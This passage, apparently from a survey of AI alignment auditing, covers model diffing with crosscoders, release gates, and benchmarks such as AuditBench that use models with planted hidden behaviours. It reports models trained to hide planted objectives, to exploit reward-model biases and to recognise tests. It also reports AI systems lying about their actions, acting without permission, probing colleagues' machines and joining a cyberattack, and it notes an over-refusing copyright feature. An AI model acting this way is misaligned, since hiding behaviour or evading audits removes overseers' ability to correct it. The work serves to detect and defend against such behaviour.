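R = ‖d(new)‖ / (‖d(new)‖ + ‖d(old)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the new one does. Training favours shared features because each one reduces the reconstruction error for both models. A crosscoder is therefore slowest to learn the features that only the new model uses, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

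Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design to counter this. Their *dedicated feature crosscoder*, which Anthropic presented in March 2026, reserves about 5% of the dictionary for each model, or roughly 6,550 of 131,072 features. A reserved feature has a direction of exactly zero in the other model, so training can't turn it into a shared one. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the new design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the standard design did, but it also produced more false positives.

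They then compared two pairs of open models, using 100 million matched activations for each pair. Two models may split the same text differently, with one treating "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The matching algorithm therefore lined up stretches of identical text and took each model's activation on the last token of each stretch.

The first pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of Qwen's reserved features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully, and amplifying the feature made it write propaganda. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and amplifying it made the model assert American superiority.

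The second pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers suppressed it, the model tried to write out song lyrics and mostly made them up, and when they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work on Chinese models had led the researchers to expect political features, but the copyright feature was new to them, so it is better evidence than the political features that the method can find things nobody is looking for.

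Anthropic reports that the method rediscovered the Communist Party feature in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Only three of the runs used the same settings, with different random starting values. Of the other two, one reserved only 1% of the dictionary for each model and the other only 3%.

| Feature | Found with 5% reserved (3 runs) | Found with 1% or 3% reserved (2 runs) |
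|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | 3 | 2 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | 2 | 1 |
| Hong Kong's political status (Qwen) | 2 | 0 |
| Taiwan's political status (Qwen) | 2 | 0 |

One of the three runs in the middle column is the original run, in which the researchers found all five features. The Communist Party feature reappeared in both reruns, and each of the others reappeared in one. An auditor who trained a single crosscoder could easily miss a narrow difference, and would do better to train several and pool their findings.

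Pooling would lengthen an already long list. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 9,262 reserved features were active and had labels that predicted where they fired. At the researchers' request, Claude flagged 602 of these that might matter for safety or ideology, and the researchers present five with clear effects under steering. Most of the flagged features concerned topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's reserved section. Both models refused requests on these topics in similar ways. "Exclusive" therefore describes how a model represents something, and two models with different representations of the same thing may still act alike. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for a first screening, followed by steering and behavioural tests.

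Anthropic suggests that a comparison of this sort might have caught the sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before the update reached the public. This is a guess, and the method has had difficulty with this kind of case. In preliminary experiments on a model and its own fine-tuned version, the researchers ran into "mirror features", a known problem that keeps crosscoders from isolating the differences. Others have worked on this case. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes training an SAE directly on the new model's activations minus the old one's, so that the whole dictionary represents the changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* prioritises directions that differ between the models during training. It reliably isolated the directions behind several behaviours that researchers had planted by narrow fine-tuning, though such behaviours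 may be unusually easy to find.

### Traces of narrow training

In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that a much simpler comparison could reveal what a model had been fine-tuned on. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began writing about cake methods when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

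This result matters for model B, whose habit may not show in its activations until someone gives it an unreviewed batch. Minder and colleagues found signs of a planted behaviour in activations on unrelated text, so the auditor didn't need to know what triggered it. They gave the readings to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to the two models. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with planted behaviours, compared with 39% for an agent that had no readings but could send 50 prompts. It also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without readings.

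Unfortunately, the traces seem to come from the way researchers plant behaviours. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that carried this constant signal with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the single-topic training data in all three models they tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, as one would expect if the models had overfitted.

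Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Adding unrelated text to the narrow dataset also removed most of the signal. Even one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones reduced it significantly, and when the dataset contained equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The added text sometimes weakened the planted belief itself, most of all in a small Llama model, and this may explain part of the drop.

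Model B acquired its habit while learning many tasks, most of them unrelated to invoices, so it would be surprising if it represented unpaid duplicates at the start of every web page. A tool that finds 91% of narrowly planted behaviours could therefore find a much smaller share of the dispositions that arise by accident in a full training run, and nobody has a comparable figure for those. The method of planting also matters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, includes some trained on documents and some trained on demonstrations, and the document-trained models are easier to audit. A comparison of weights in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* improved substantially on earlier methods for the document-trained models but stayed close to the baseline for the demonstration-trained ones.

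Diluting the data doesn't erase every trace. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the models' logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. At each position in ordinary web text, they subtracted the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and noted which tokens had gained most. Then they counted how often each token made the list. In an article about tax, "cake" might go from extremely unlikely to very unlikely. No reader of the model's answers would notice the change, but it shows up in the count. The method worked better than comparing activations at every level of dilution, including when there was twice as much unrelated text as narrow text. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. This makes the October 2025 result less discouraging, though researchers had deliberately put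 these behaviours there.

### Comparing only the answers

*Diff Mining* works from logits, which are outputs, so it already doesn't require looking inside the model. An even simpler approach is to collect both models' answers and have a language model describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026), giving 1,000 real user prompts to both models in a pair. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".

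They compared this simple method with one that feeds the same answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE to find features that fire more often on one model's answers. A judge then checked the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts, recording how often each hypothesis applied and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. The two methods scored about equally on both measures, but the simple one produced more general descriptions.

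| Models compared | What the methods found |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Both found the harmful advice. Only the simple method found that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Neither found the assumption. |
| Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Both found more tables in the preview version (13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%). |

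This result shouldn't be read as a defeat for interpretability, because both methods used only the answers. The SAE was in the third model, not in the models under comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how a crosscoder or OpenAI's ranking would have done. It does set a standard for them. An auditor can have a language model read 1,000 pairs of answers without access to any weights, and an expensive white-box comparison should have to find things that this misses.

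Gemma never expressed its assumption about the user's gender in the answers the researchers collected, and few of the prompts gave it any occasion to. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption. The harmful financial advice did appear in the answers, but rarely. The hypothesis about it applied to 3.4% of the new prompts, about 17 of the 500, and correctly identified the model every time. If model B's habit showed up once in 10,000 ordinary prompts, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no example.

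### What the two models share

Comparing two models shows only their differences, so it misses any faults they share. Suppose last year's invoice model also paid duplicates in unreviewed batches, where nobody noticed. Even a perfect comparison would then show that B handles duplicates just as its predecessor did. This would reassure the company, although it trusted the earlier model partly because that model had passed the same inadequate tests.

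DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is built on Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder comparing it with an American model found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that only the DeepSeek model had. If an auditor had instead used Qwen3-8B as the trusted predecessor, the crosscoder would probably have classed that feature as shared, and the list of differences would have left out the censorship.

An early project, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, justified the approach by arguing that fine-tuning probably changes most of the mechanisms relevant to safety. The work on emergent misalignment supports only part of this. Fine-tuning did change how active the toxic persona was, and a comparison could detect the change. But Wang and colleagues think the model had learned the persona earlier, in *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to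 predict text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) further supports this view by extracting the persona's directions before any harmful fine-tuning. An earlier model can therefore contain most of what a bad disposition needs, and a comparison would flag the disposition only once later training made it more active.

If a company always compares a model with the one just before it, a disposition may grow a little with each release and never produce a difference large enough to investigate. The company can reduce this risk by using an older reference. Comparing with a model from five releases back would expose the total change, but auditors would also have to sort through five releases' worth of harmless changes, so the comparison would save much less work. The furthest back an auditor can go is the pre-trained model, which has no trusted predecessor.

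Another option is to use several references at once. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared dictionary on four open models from different developers. They fitted a fifth model to it and trained a second dictionary on whatever the shared one failed to reconstruct. To test the method, they planted three odd objectives, one of them promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in the second dictionary in all six runs, three for each model with different random starting values.

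With a panel like this, a fault inherited from one predecessor can still stand out if the other models lack it. A fault common to the whole panel would go into the shared dictionary along with everything else they share. The auditor could still find it by reading the shared features, but the comparison would give no reason to single it out.

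## How would an internal finding become a decision to train, discard or release?

Suppose an auditor finds that model B has a feature for "someone will check this", and that weakening the feature makes B pay a duplicate invoice. The company's options depend on whether B is in training, finished or in use. During training, the company can change the data or stop the run. Once B is finished, the company can choose model A instead or decide not to release B. If customers already use B, the company can withdraw it.

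### Five gates

In the table below, a false alarm means the company acted on a finding about a model that was fine. A miss means the model had a bad disposition and the audit found nothing.

| Gate | Finding that could trigger it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | A tendency traced to particular examples | Some useful data | The model learns the tendency, and a later gate has to catch it |
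| Stop or roll back a run | A worrying feature that rises between checkpoints | Computing time and a later release | Further training builds on the fault |
| Choose among finished runs | A tendency that one candidate has and another lacks | A slightly weaker or dearer product | The faulty candidate goes forward |
| Withhold release | An internal state that causes harmful conduct | The income from a finished model | Harm to users and outsiders |
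| Withdraw a deployed model | The same, found after release | Disruption for everyone who relies on the model | The harm continues |

Acting on a mistaken finding does the least harm when the action is to discard training data. The team preparing the data could probably drop a few thousand examples without asking anyone senior. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found a fault in the data when it traced answers in the wrong language to badly translated prompts. A developer could also filter data with OpenAI's toxic persona feature, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on each new batch and rejecting any batch that raised the feature's activation. OpenAI's experiment suggests this could catch bad data earlier than a behavioural test would.

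Anthropic has tried screening training data without examining model internals. According to *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's former safety goals, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a recent rerun also flagged nothing. These results are mildly reassuring about the data, but someone who reads examples one at a time could easily pass the data that produced model B if every answer is correct and the only problem is that every prompt mentions a reviewer.

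A company might take the bigger step of stopping a run when a worrying feature grows stronger from one checkpoint to the next. It might then go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data or a different scoring rule. OpenAI halted training in August 2026, though not because of any reported internal finding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model trains on graded attempts at tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment.

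The pause followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's own models had taken part. There were also early signs that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly attributed the pause to unreleased models showing "various degrees of misalignment", in a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. It is unclear from the remark whether the evidence came from tests, incidents or the models' internals.

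A company's top leaders make decisions of this size. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Besides idle computers, the leadership has to consider the timing of releases. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the August pause could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

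In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a standing requirement for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make that documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. An internal reading could be part of such an argument, though probably a small part. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about a safety case written for a real deployment, describes how a team defended a few dozen small claims, then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine pathways to harm to explain how the evidence fitted together.

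A company can choose among finished runs on weaker evidence, because it only has to show that A looks better on this point and is otherwise good enough, not that B is dangerous. If the reading is wrong, the company ends up with a model that costs slightly more to run. But repeating an entire frontier training run to get a spare candidate would be extremely expensive, so the candidates are more likely to differ only in the last stages of training.

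A finding can block any step of a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates sandboxed research, deployment inside the company and deployment to the public. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. A model that passes may soon be writing its developer's code, so if the evaluation misses a problem, the model can do damage before any customer sees it.

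OpenAI has also suspended its own staff's access to a model. The model, trained for very long tasks, had failed in ways that tests before deployment hadn't caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. To check the new monitoring, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. In one of those misses, the model found that a resource had disappeared, explored other live machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees.

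After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role (Fortune, 2026). It could take both steps because the models ran on computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, so its last chance to stop an open model is before release.

### Keeping the audit apart from training

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an early case for using interpretability in these decisions. He argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that behaviour alone is unreliable for finding deceit, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is unreliable for finding terrorists. The long-run aim is a "brain scan" with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Amodei compared its use to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing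 a drug and scanning again to see whether the drug is working. He expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

In a more exact version of the proposal, given in a footnote to the essay, Amodei wants ordinary alignment methods to serve as the training set and interpretability as the test set. In machine learning, developers adjust a model on a training set and measure it on a test set kept out of training. If test examples leak into training, a good score may show only that the model has adapted to the test. Developers should therefore be very hesitant to use interpretability findings as a training signal for production models. They should also avoid consulting the findings too often during one run, because each consultation passes a little information from the test into training.

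The amount of information depends on the gate. If a company audits eight checkpoints once and keeps the one with the cleanest reading, its choice carries at most three bits, since three yes-or-no answers can pick one of eight. If it does this 100 times in a run, continuing each time from the cleanest checkpoint, the total can reach 300 bits. Amodei doesn't say how many consultations are too many. But his rule conflicts with the costs in the table. Acting on a false alarm costs the least early in training, when a company would be tempted to consult the audit repeatedly. A single audit just before release leaks the least information, but acting on its result costs the most.

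Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027 and bet that it would become a dependable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. He also thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

### What Anthropic promised and what it reported

In February 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Safety Roadmap that turned part of this ambition into a goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", with a target date of October 1. The company would assess each important new model using interpretability and other methods, and aimed for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could manage the interpretability parts of these assessments and high confidence about the rest. It warned that interpretability work on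 a new frontier model might not be finished by the model's first release date, in which case the findings would come too late for the release decision.

Anthropic would complete the audit before publicly releasing a model significantly more capable than those in its previous risk report. For internal use, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow a temporary deployment before the audit, provided that the company finishes the audit and seeks another approval within a reasonable time. Anthropic said that its risk reports would examine these decisions.

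Auditing after deployment has some merit. OpenAI learned about its long-running model's failures from internal use after its tests had missed them, and an auditor can do more with records of real work than with test prompts alone. But the goal definitely covered internal models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the audit follows deployment, such a model works for a while before anyone has finished examining its dispositions, and a "reasonable period" has no fixed length.

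Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, 2026. It reported that its public constitution was up to date, that it had published constitution scores for every model it assessed, and that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, with evidence in all recent system cards. It had also tested its alignment arguments on models with planted behaviours, though less extensively than intended. It had dropped the routine data review.

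The update doesn't state whether interpretability added signal beyond behavioural methods. It probably added some, given the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's language switching and the test awareness that models did not express in words. But Anthropic had set no measure for this. For another goal that it closed on the same day, it had promised an automated method for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that would do at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty. The automated method matched or beat the best human submission on all 24 combinations of question and safeguard that Anthropic compared. An equivalent measure for interpretability would count the faults that audits found and behavioural tests missed, and how many of those faults altered a decision. In the February goal, Anthropic committed to audit and to publish, but it named no finding that would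 stop a deployment.

Anthropic has not yet replaced its old alignment goal. It says it is reflecting on which goals are most effective, and for now it promises only to keep its public constitution current. In the October version of its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still expects to be doing systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. It also planned to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with deeper access to models and internal information than evaluators usually get, so someone other than the developer would see the evidence when a decision is made.

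### Correcting a behavioural test from the inside

Evidence from a model's internals can affect a release decision without directly revealing a disposition. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's misalignment tests. It was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it was well behaved or just suspected it was being tested.

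They used a very simple form of steering. They took the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the second from the first:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

While the model worked through the misalignment tests, they subtracted v from its activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, and its measured rate of misbehaviour changed. Nanda doesn't give the new rate, so his account doesn't show how misleading the original rate of zero was. The lesson he draws about method is that subtracting one direction contributed to this result, while the ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models did not.

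Weakening the reviewer feature in the invoice models would serve the same purpose. If B then flagged only 310 of the 500 duplicates, the company's managers would have an ordinary test result that they could understand without knowing what a feature is.

The auditor has to check any change in the rate against the usual controls, because the direction might encode something besides test awareness, such as general caution, and removing caution could make an honest model careless. An unchanged rate is also hard to interpret, because the subtraction may have failed to remove the suspicion. The corrected score is therefore a better guide than the original zero, but it is still an estimate of how the model would behave in real use. The auditor also has to know which belief to suppress, which was easier with test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 than it would be with B's reviewer.

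### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch within weeks. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

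Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these two reasons, which both concern what the model did in tests. An evaluator can check the first by comparing the model's report with the log of its actions, and the second by reading the log. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, gives the same reasons, and neither Ray nor Zeff reports evidence from the model's activations or weights. OpenAI has interpretability researchers and may have examined the model's internals, but judging by the public evidence, it based the decision on the model's behaviour.

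The case shows that a developer will sometimes withhold a finished model. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withheld one that passed its tests but had a worrying internal reading. OpenAI did say earlier that month that alignment audits need techniques that do not depend solely on examining a model's written reasoning, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

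### Would anyone act on a reading alone?

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a reason to doubt that an internal finding alone would be enough to prompt strong action. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems their developers can't trust, imagines a tool that reads honest predictions from a model's internals. The tool reports that an action will have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people who examine the action can't see how it would cause harm, even after an explanation. Redwood thinks this report wouldn't persuade enough people to take strong and expensive action, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. It expects the same of a deception probe that fires suspiciously when researchers give the model a fake chance to escape. In Redwood's view, persuasive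 evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

Amodei had expected nearly the opposite. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI was dangerous, and that hardly any slowdown would be possible without truly compelling evidence. OpenAI's record in 2026 fits Redwood's view better. OpenAI paused training after an attack and signs of a dangerous capability, withdrew the long-running model after incidents, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after failed tests. This is weak support because no one has reported a case in which a company faced a costly decision with strong evidence from a model's internals but no bad behaviour.

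The objection also matters less at some gates than at others. A data team can act on a doubtful reading because a false alarm does little harm, and a company with two similar candidates doesn't have to convince the public before choosing one. Redwood points out that staff who do believe the evidence could add countermeasures or adjust how they use the model, as long as this isn't very expensive. Understandable evidence matters most at release and withdrawal, where the company gives up income or customers lose a product.

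The main reply, which Redwood also makes, is that an internal finding can tell researchers where to look for behaviour. In the invoice case, the feature for "someone will check this" would lead the auditor to try a night batch that no one will review. If B pays the duplicates, the auditor can show the managers the prompt and the payments, so nobody has to trust the feature. Redwood also cautions that with enough searching, an auditor might get any model to look misaligned, so the search has to be visibly restrained. One plain prompt about a night batch would be convincing, unlike a bizarre prompt selected from a million attempts.

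Internals can also help explain behaviour already observed. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model may have meant to weaken the monitoring or may have been confused, and a company is unlikely to respond properly until someone makes a rigorous case for one explanation. Redwood accepts this use but would give the internal evidence only minor or moderate weight. It would give the evidence more weight if the reasoning that researchers read from the model was plainly malign and also predicted what the model went on to do.

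Finally, a developer could decide how to respond before there is any finding. Redwood suggests commitments that an internal detection would trigger, perhaps even a binding contract, which would work as a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. For example, a developer might commit to delaying release if suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested raises its rate of serious misbehaviour by more than two percentage points. Managers would then follow a rule they had already accepted, and the argument over what counts as convincing evidence would happen before a finished product depended on it. To choose a sensible threshold, they would need to know how often the reading is wrong, which researchers can measure most directly on models whose hidden behaviour they already know.

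## How often do audits find a behaviour that was planted on purpose?

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, it can count how often the auditors succeed.

### The game with 52 biases

Several later experiments reuse the game from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The game involves a reward model, an AI system that grades a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human judgement. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high grades to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette.

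The organisers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to believe, partly through documents written by an AI, that reward models have 52 particular biases. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it went on to exploit the other 5 as well. The only thing connecting the 52 habits is the belief that reward models like them, so the organisers could be confident that the model generally tended to do whatever it thought would get a high grade. At first the model readily admitted this, but the organisers trained it to stop, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

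Four teams then investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, the organisers gave each team one of the habits and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams, all with access to a sample of the training data, gave the right cause and identified the 52 biases. The fourth team did not have that access. The three teams made their breakthrough when they found the few documents about reward-model biases, because they could then read the list in the documents or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

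Only one team worked without the data, so the game can't separate the effect of the data from the skill of the team, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The winning teams found documents in the data that explained the behaviour. That method may not be available in a real audit, since no one wrote a document explaining that model B pays duplicate invoices when nobody will review them.

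The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. One feature was also active on training documents about reward-model biases. Anthropic found these documents equally well by using the same sentence in a *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The prompt and the documents both concern unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so an auditor could match them without looking inside the model. The researcher's success therefore doesn't show that the method extracts knowledge the model is concealing.

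Semantic search failed when the auditor started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette, because searching the data with the recipe finds only other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, its active features included some for reward-model biases as well as some for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is much better evidence for the sparse autoencoder, because an omelette recipe contains no clue about reward models. However, the auditor needs a symptom to start from, and model B showed none in its test.

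### Replacing the human teams

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the game to an AI agent, which can start over without remembering earlier attempts. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may be somewhat too high.

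Two other agents did different jobs. One wrote a behavioural test for a fault that a researcher had described, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the fault from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. The agents faced different models and tasks, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap between 88% for testing a named fault and 13% for working out what the fault is is consistent with the first task being much easier.

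The game is much harder without the training data. When Anthropic reran it that way in 2026, even agents with natural language autoencoders usually missed the motive. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried another approach on a replica of the model. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked.

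Over 100 questions, the replica's answers revealed 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter attached and 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. A company that acted on these answers could train away the 16 habits without removing the tendency that produced them.

### AuditBench

A developer wants to know how often an auditing method works across many objectives, which a game with one planted objective cannot show. AuditBench provides 56 models with planted behaviours for measuring this. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes a problem's tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of two planting methods and two concealment methods.

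The researchers planted a behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. To conceal it, they then trained the model on attempts to make it confess, using one of two methods. The simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, has the model imitate answers that contain no confession. The other, KTO, also gives it examples of confessions to avoid. Before the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in reply to about 51% of the test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1% respectively.

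The auditor is an AI agent that talks to a model, keeps a log and finishes with up to ten guesses. It succeeds if another AI model judges that any of them captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations. In the default configuration the agent could only chat, and each of the others added one tool:

- Four were black-box tools. The agent could write the beginning of the model's answer (*prefilling*), have the model write the user's messages (*user sampling*), have it continue a raw piece of text (*text completion*), or read reports from Petri, an automated tester.
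- Three were "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.
- Five were white-box tools. They comprised a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next word) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

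In the results published in March 2026, the default agent found the planted behaviour in about 37% of runs. Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion did best, at more than 50%. White-box tools helped in some cases, mostly on easier models, but even the best of them had a lower success rate than those two methods.

Black-box tools soon lost their lead. In April, Shenoy and colleagues gave the same agent their introspection adapter, and the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The adapter doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an auditor needs the model's weights to attach it but then reads ordinary answers instead of activations.

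These averages hide large differences between models. The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents, with the behaviour concealed by the simpler method, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations, with the behaviour concealed by KTO. On this harder group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The behaviour itself matters at least as much. A model that flatters users in nearly every answer is easy to catch by talking to it, but one that criticises AI regulation only when someone brings up a specific law is harder to catch, as these results for one such model show.

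| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder listed features for AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model showed its bias. But two black-box tools, which don't use the activations, did better.

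The behaviour most like model B's is what AuditBench calls contextual optimism. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The default agent rarely found it, and none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling asks the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. Under the simpler concealment method, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

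The trick worked because the model had learned about such users in training. If B's training prompts always mentioned a reviewer, B might write prompts that mention one too. An auditor who noticed this could try a batch of prompts that don't mention a reviewer.

### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran the tool on a model, and a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether the tool's output pointed towards it. Some tools passed this test but didn't make the agent more successful. The researchers call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap*.

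One cause is that agents neglect good tools. Agents never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours that agents with the plain version found only about 15% of the time. The scaffolding helps because it makes the agent try many prompts at once.

Other tools mislead agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and agents spent their time on these. On the easiest group of models, agents' success rate was 11 points lower with honesty steering than with chat alone, and 5 points lower with Petri's reports.

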